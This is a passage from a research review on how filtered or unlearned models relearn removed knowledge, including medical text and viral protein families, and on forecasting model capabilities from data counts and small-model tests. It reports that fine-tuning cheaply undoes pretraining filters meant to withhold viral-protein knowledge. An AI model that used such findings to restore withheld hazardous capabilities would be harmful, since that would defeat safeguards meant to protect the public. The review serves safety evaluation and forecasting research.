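|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
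| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression made the removed knowledge about twenty times harder to relearn, and its advantage grew with model size. That model's loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's. Suppression did somewhat more damage than filtering alone to biology, the closest subject that was meant to be kept.

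A model's performance before fine-tuning was a poor guide to how quickly it would relearn the removed knowledge. The largest RMU model initially did worse on medical exam questions than the suppressed one, yet it needed only a fourteenth as many tokens to recover. Recovery also depended on whether ordinary and suppression steps shared the optimizer's running record of past gradients. Most experiments kept separate records. When a 224-million-parameter model used a shared record, its medical loss rose about three times as much as with separate records, but most of the extra increase disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning, and the model recovered sooner overall.

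At the average length of a web document, 0.10 million tokens is about 75 documents and 2.09 million is about 1,550. Even the larger amount is only 0.010% of the model's pretraining data.

The use of loss on PubMed as the target probably explains much of this. The unfiltered model learned medicine from educational web pages, so research text was fairly unfamiliar to it too. A filtered model that trains on PubMed directly can quickly pick up the vocabulary and style of research papers, which lowers its loss without teaching it much medicine. Results on the exam questions support this explanation. When Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning to about 16 million tokens, the suppressed model still did worse on the questions than the filtered one, long after both had reached the PubMed target.

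The filtered models also had little to recover, because a model with a billion parameters knows little medicine even without filtering. They had kept their English, their general science and most of their biology, so fine-tuning only had to add what was specific to medicine. These results come from one pretraining run per model, and nobody has tested whether the advantage of suppression keeps growing in much larger models.

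### Recovery in protein models

Maiwald and colleagues measured how much further training it took to relearn removed knowledge, over a wider range of model sizes. Their models learn about proteins by predicting hidden parts of a sequence, and each trained on about 315 billion tokens. They used four filters. The narrowest removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the collection. The second covered viruses that infect any organism whose cells have a nucleus, and the third covered all viral proteins. The broadest also covered close relatives of viral proteins and removed 4.8% of the collection.

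They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed families and recorded how much computing it took to match an unfiltered model of the same size. For the broadest filter, the results in exaFLOPs (units of 10^18 arithmetic operations) were:

| Parameters | Predicting viral sequences | Predicting the effects of viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under 0.15 |
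| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | Under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | 4.8 to 7.1 |

Even 24 exaFLOPs costs less than $80 in chip time. It is about 0.4% of the compute used to pretrain the largest model, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* also costs under $100, although that took up to 305 million tokens of text. These figures exclude the work of finding suitable data. Finding it is easy for proteins, because most sequences are public, but may be the main obstacle for other subjects.

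Larger protein models needed more compute to regain the removed knowledge, both because they use more compute per token and because they needed more tokens. They improved faster with each step, but took longer to match the unfiltered models because those were so much better. In Glarou and Jaggi's filtered language models, the number of tokens needed hardly changed with size, so the protein result may not carry over to text. The protein result also rests on a single training run per model.

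### When the components of a skill remain

Quick learning does not always mean that a model once had the knowledge. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026), chess models learned to get out of check from very little data, although they had never been trained to do it. A player in check may only make moves that end the check. Positions with a player in check, about 7% of the total, stayed in the text that the models read, but Marosi and Antal left the replies out of the loss, so the models were never trained to predict them.

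The models had learned much of the skill from the rest of the game. One with 64 million parameters gave about half its probability to moves that would have been legal without the check. Among the legal replies, though, the one it rated most probable was the move actually played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a normally trained model and 30% by chance. It could already distinguish good replies from bad and mainly needed to learn which ones were legal.

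When Marosi and Antal put the missing replies back into training, the most advanced models reached a set level of skill with 0.10% to 0.78% of the tokens that a new model needed, or 3.1% to 7.5% if the count includes a warm-up period for the optimizer. To check whether trained models learn everything faster, they also taught an arbitrary rule that scrambled the correct replies in a fixed way. The two rules were equally hard for new models, but the trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled one. Much of the reduction therefore came from their existing chess knowledge.

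The saving grew as the models improved at everything else. For chess, the cost relative to starting from scratch was roughly

$$\text{relative cost}\approx 0.30\times 10^{-1.12\,s}$$

Here s is how far, in log-odds, a normally trained model at the same stage of general progress would exceed the set level of skill. At s = 0, regaining the missing skill takes 30% as much training as learning it from scratch, and at s = 2 it takes about 0.17%. Marosi and Antal found a similar rate for web text and a slower one for chemical formulas. They also found that a 7-billion-parameter model quickly regained the programming language Rust after they had filtered almost all of it from the model's training text.

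This fits the result for talkie, which had no modern programming to build on and still solved fewer than 5% of repair tasks after training on 100,000 transcripts. It also means that relearning a skill from little data is weak evidence that the model had hidden knowledge of it. A useful comparison is with a model that never had the skill but is equally good at everything related to it.

The effect also depended on what the new examples covered. Marosi and Antal took a chess model that had seen no checks and trained it on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which a player can't block with another piece. The probability the model gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% in new positions of that kind, but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. The model learned only the kind of reply in its examples, whereas in Deeb and Roger's unlearned models, training on some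 facts brought back others that weren't in the training data.

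## Forecasting capabilities from counts of training data

If a model needs a certain number of exposures to learn a skill, then counting how often the skill appears in a corpus should show how much of that corpus the model must be trained on to learn it. A developer could then forecast a planned model's abilities before paying to train it. The main theory behind this idea gives precise forecasts, but its assumptions hold only in part. The most successful forecasting methods so far use tests of small models and don't count documents.

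### Skills as separate units

As language models and their training data grow, average loss falls smoothly, yet some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation for both. They assume that everything a model learns comes in separate units, which they call quanta. A unit can be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill, and a model has either learned it or not. Models learn the most useful units first, and the frequencies of the units follow a power law. If k is a unit's rank, from the most common to the rarest, the fraction of predictions that it helps with is

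$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes all the fractions add up to 1. If α is 0.4, the tenth unit is about 25 times rarer than the first.

Suppose that a model needs τ examples to learn any unit and has enough parameters to store them all. In a training set of D examples, unit k comes up about Dp_k times, so the model learns every unit for which this is at least τ. For the last unit it learns, number n, the two are equal. Solving Dp_n = τ gives

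$$n\propto\left(\frac{D}{\tau}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$$

To get the loss, suppose that predictions that need a certain unit have a loss of b before the model learns it and a afterwards. The average loss is then a plus a penalty of b − a for every prediction that needs a missing unit:

$$L_n=a+(b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k\;\approx\;a+\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

Replacing n with its value from the previous formula gives the loss as a function of data:

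$$L(D)-a\;\propto\;D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

This curve is smooth, even though the model learns each unit in a single jump, because it averages many small jumps that happen at different times.

Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.083 from how loss falls with size in the Pythia models. At that value, ten times as much data lets a model learn 8.4 times as many units but lowers the avoidable part of its loss by only 16%, because the new units are so rare that they hardly affect the average loss. If the theory is right, a model can therefore gain many new abilities while its loss improves only slightly.

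### How much data a rarer skill needs

The amount of data needed for a given skill is

$$D_k=\frac{\tau}{p_k}$$

A skill that is ten times rarer therefore needs ten times as much training data, whatever the value of α. Suppose the threshold is 250 documents and one document in a million demonstrates skill A. The model must train on 250 million documents, or about 340 billion tokens at the average length of a web document. If only one document in ten million demonstrates skill B, the model must train on 3.4 trillion tokens.

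A different mixture of sources changes these figures. If source s makes up a fraction w_s of the documents, and a fraction p_{k,s} of that source demonstrates the skill, then

$$p_k=\sum_s w_s\,p_{k,s}$$

Suppose that skill B appears only in code files and skill A only in other text. Raising the share of code from 5% to 20% makes skill B four times as common. It also cuts the share of other text from 95% to 80%, so skill A becomes a little rarer:

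| Skill | Tokens needed with 5% code | Tokens needed with 20% code |
|---|---|---|
| A, found only outside code | 340 billion | 400 billion |
| B, found only in code | 3.4 trillion | 840 billion |

The saving for skill B depends on having enough different code files. If the developer only repeats the old ones, the model gets more exposures but no new examples. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the same theory to training with several passes over a corpus, and assumes that further passes create no new rare skills. The number of skills then depends on both the amount of unique data and the size of the model.

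The formula also implies that a model will learn any skill, however rare, if it trains on enough text. That conflicts with Gu and colleagues' finding that models learned almost nothing from biographies when they made up less than a critical share of the training data, even in much longer runs.

### Are skills really separate?

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on data built to fit it. They made 500 versions of a puzzle in which a small network takes a string of 100 binary digits and predicts whether three particular digits add up to an odd or an even number. Each version uses a different set of three digits, and the frequencies of the versions follow a power law. The loss on each version stayed flat at first and then dropped, while the average loss over all versions fell smoothly. The number of versions learned grew with the amount of data roughly as the formula predicts. These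 results confirm that the mechanism can work, but ordinary text may not divide so neatly into separate skills.

In real language models, the evidence is mixed. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on several units, which larger models acquire one by one. That may be true, but with enough unobserved units the theory could fit almost any curve. They acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one training run for each size.

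A power law in the loss doesn't settle the question either, because theories without sudden jumps can predict one. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from the structure of the data, but suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses only measurable statistics of the language, not a list of skills, to predict how fast loss falls with more data.

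Averages can hide sudden improvements. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues that split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the mean had obscured. Test scores can also miss gradual progress. The models in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) gradually built up useful internal features while they were still failing a task, then suddenly mastered it, so a forecaster who looked only at the score would have had no warning.

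### Why one threshold does not fit every skill

The theory uses the same τ for every skill. Even in the puzzle experiment, a version that was ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as many training steps to learn, instead of the expected ten.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) explains why learning time need not be inversely proportional to frequency. Inverse proportionality makes sense for the simplest training algorithm, in which a skill's effect on the parameters is proportional to how often it comes up. In the paper's alternative, the Domino model, a network learns skills one after another, each taking about the same time, so a skill's position in the order determines when the network learns it. With the frequencies from the puzzle experiment, a skill that is ten times rarer is about 5.2 times further down the order, so the network would need about 5.2 times as many steps to reach it.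 The measured figure of 6.5 is between this prediction and the factor of 10 predicted by inverse proportionality. The paper doesn't present the Domino model as a full account of how loss scales.

The threshold can also vary for a single skill. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten Pythia training runs at each model size, each with a different random seed. The ability to do a simple repetition task appeared at different points in different runs, and it never appeared in some runs of the smallest models. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models generally learned the task earlier. A forecast for a single run should therefore be a range of probabilities, particularly if the model is barely large enough for the task.

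A more serious problem with counting examples is that τ depends on what else the model knows. Zeng and colleagues' models needed fewer examples of zero after pretraining on English, and Marosi and Antal's chess models needed far less data on checks once they knew the rest of the game. Michaud and colleagues treated skills as independent but suggest that a hierarchy, in which some skills depend on others, might be more realistic.

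### The order in which skills emerge

If some skills depend on others, models should learn the component skills first. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, using 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. The simple tasks included copying a string, changing "run" to "running", naming a country's capital and translating a word. Most of the composite tasks chained such steps together. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires both the "-ing" form and capital letters.

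The researchers followed ten models from four families (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, LLM360 and Pythia), ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a task as having emerged at the first saved checkpoint where the model got more than 80% of the answers right. Copying emerged early in every model, followed by changing letter case, then changing word forms, then translation. The harder and composite tasks mostly emerged last.

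Liu and colleagues measured agreement between models with rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.81 over all 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The correlation between the two LLM360 models was 0.87, although one had trained largely on ordinary language and the other on a mixture with much more code.

The result depends on the definition of emergence. When the researchers defined it as reaching a certain fraction of a model's own best score, rather than a fixed threshold, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They suggest that a weak model can reach half of a poor best score early without being able to do the task. This is a good reason to prefer a fixed threshold, but it also means that the stable order describes when models become competent more than how their scores rise.

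Composite tasks usually emerged after their components, though with many exceptions. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than either component. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in 3, all of which involved finding a first letter, it emerged before both. The figure of 54 may overstate how fixed the order is, because models almost never learned the composites that required spelling a word backwards, and a composite that never emerges counts as no earlier than its components.

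Liu and colleagues then tried to predict the learning curve of each of 26 composite tasks without using that task's scores. For each task, they averaged the model's internal state over prompts that it answered correctly. They predicted the held-out task's curve from those of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar internal states. Depending on the model, the predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation over time. The average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points of accuracy. When they used only simple tasks for the prediction, the error grew by 13.5 points on average, so knowing how a model learns the components isn't enough to fully predict when it will combine them.

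The method can reconstruct how a model's existing skill developed during training, but it can't predict when a future model will gain a skill that no model has yet. It needs prompts that the model already answers correctly, and it uses the other tasks' scores from the same stage of training. The study also didn't count how often each task came up in the training data, so it is unclear whether copying comes first because it is easy, because text is full of repetition, or both. Agreement between models trained on different data doesn't settle the question, since what is common in one large corpus tends to be common in others.

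### Fine-tuning small models to forecast larger ones

A forecaster can avoid counting training documents by testing how close today's models are to a skill. When models perform at chance, their scores give no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning lets weaker models do a task, and that with more fine-tuning examples, even weaker models can do it. By measuring this shift and extrapolating back to almost no fine-tuning, they could estimate when a model would succeed with only a few examples in its prompt.

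They described a model by its pretraining loss L, because models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. Accuracy stays at a floor B until the loss falls to a point E and then rises in a straight line. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples m:

$$\text{accuracy}=B+A\,\max\bigl(E(m)-L,\;0\bigr),\qquad E(m)=k(\log m)^{\gamma}+c$$

Here A, B, k, γ and c are constants fitted to the results. Suppose that models fine-tuned on several thousand examples begin to succeed at a loss of 2.2, and models fine-tuned on a few hundred begin to succeed at 2.1. Extending the curve down to the handful of examples in a prompt might give a loss of 1.9. The forecaster can then use an ordinary scaling law, which predicts loss from training compute, to estimate the compute needed to reach that loss.

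Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the curve to checkpoints of the smallest model, which had shown little or no ability on the tasks, and checked the forecasts against the larger two. On all four benchmarks, the predicted point was within 0.1 of the true loss.

Snell and colleagues then left out the later checkpoints to see how early the forecast would have worked. For MMLU, the first successful model took 4.3 times as much compute as the best model used for the forecast. The ratio was 3.9 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical and 1.9 for common-sense questions. They contrast these ratios with the 1,000-fold range that OpenAI reported for tasks on which small models already had some success.

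Snell and colleagues also forecast how large a LLaMA 2 model would have to be to begin solving the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS. The released models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of the problems. After fine-tuning them on various amounts of APPS data, the researchers estimated that success would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this forecast because Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model of that size.

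It is unclear why the method works. Fine-tuning may bring out an ability the model already has, or it may speed up learning that further pretraining would have produced anyway. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists this as an open question, along with the method's short range. The answer matters for skills missing from the pretraining data. Fine-tuning can teach such a skill directly, but more pretraining on the same data may never teach it, so the method could forecast an ability that never appears. LittleLearner, for example, gained almost nothing on Grade 8 mathematics from greater size.

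### Making the test easier instead

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, treat fine-tuning as one way of giving a model adjustable help. They didn't repeat the fine-tuning experiment but gave help during the test. In one version, the prompt contains the first part of a worked solution. In another, it contains the whole solution with some of the words hidden. In a third, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each token that the weaker model writes. Small models that score near zero without help then start to get some answers right, and their scores can show a trend.

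Accuracy rises along an S-shaped curve in the amount of help H and the logarithm of training compute C:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx \ell+(A-\ell)\,\sigma(\beta_1C+\beta_2H+\beta_3)$$

where σ is a function that climbs from 0 to 1, ℓ and A are the lower and upper limits of the curve, and the β values are fitted constants. The full version also stops accuracy from falling below a fitted floor. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

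Van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10^20 operations to forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23, 1,000 times as much compute. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%, while a standard forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across five model families and three benchmarks, their method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

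This is a much longer range than Snell and colleagues achieved, but the conditions were favourable. The long-range forecast used a series of models built with a single recipe, with several training runs at most sizes. With only one run at each size, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also needs correct worked solutions, so it can't be applied to a problem that nobody has solved. The main results leave out families in which every model scored zero, so they are better evidence that the method can predict when models will succeed than that it avoids predicting successes that never come.

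### What a forecaster rarely has

To apply the quantization model to a real skill, a forecaster would need to know what fraction of predictions the skill improves, which is harder to measure than a count of documents. Few developers publish their training data, and skills are hard to count even in an open corpus. Michaud and colleagues tried to discover skills automatically by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how they affected the parameters of a small Pythia model. Some groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is roughly consistent with the theory but far too imprecise to give the frequency of any one skill.

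Uncertainty about the threshold then multiplies uncertainty about the count. Skill B appears in one document in ten million. If that count could be wrong by a factor of three either way and the threshold could be anywhere from 250 to 2,500 documents, the model might need anywhere from 1.1 trillion to 100 trillion tokens. Recent open-weight models train on 15 to 40 trillion, so the forecast is too wide to show whether they already have the skill. Document counts work better for forecasting knowledge of facts, because accuracy across thousands of questions rises gradually and errors on single facts matter less.

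Better knowledge of a skill's components would narrow the range by showing how much the model still has to learn from direct examples. Liu and colleagues knew the components of their composite tasks because they had built the tasks themselves, but nobody has a complete list of the components of repairing software or planning an experiment.

Pretraining counts also leave out whatever a model learns later. For example, talkie learned to repair software only in later training, so pretraining counts would have forecast no such ability. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) addresses the related problem of choosing which pretrained model to put through expensive training as a coding agent. Many pretrained models can't yet format a command to a tool correctly, so testing them directly is a poor way to measure their potential. The study instead evaluated them using records of successful work by fully trained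 agents. For ten pairs of models, its three measures ranked the pretrained versions in nearly the same order as the final coding scores of their trained counterparts. This helps a developer compare candidates, but only if some agent has already solved the tasks.

Last, a forecast needs a sound elicitation test, because the same model can pass or fail depending on how much help it gets. In Snell and colleagues' experiments, a few hundred fine-tuning examples often enabled models to do tasks they had failed when only prompted. A developer who plans to release a model's weights should therefore forecast what the model could do after fine-tuning, since anyone who downloads it can supply those examples.
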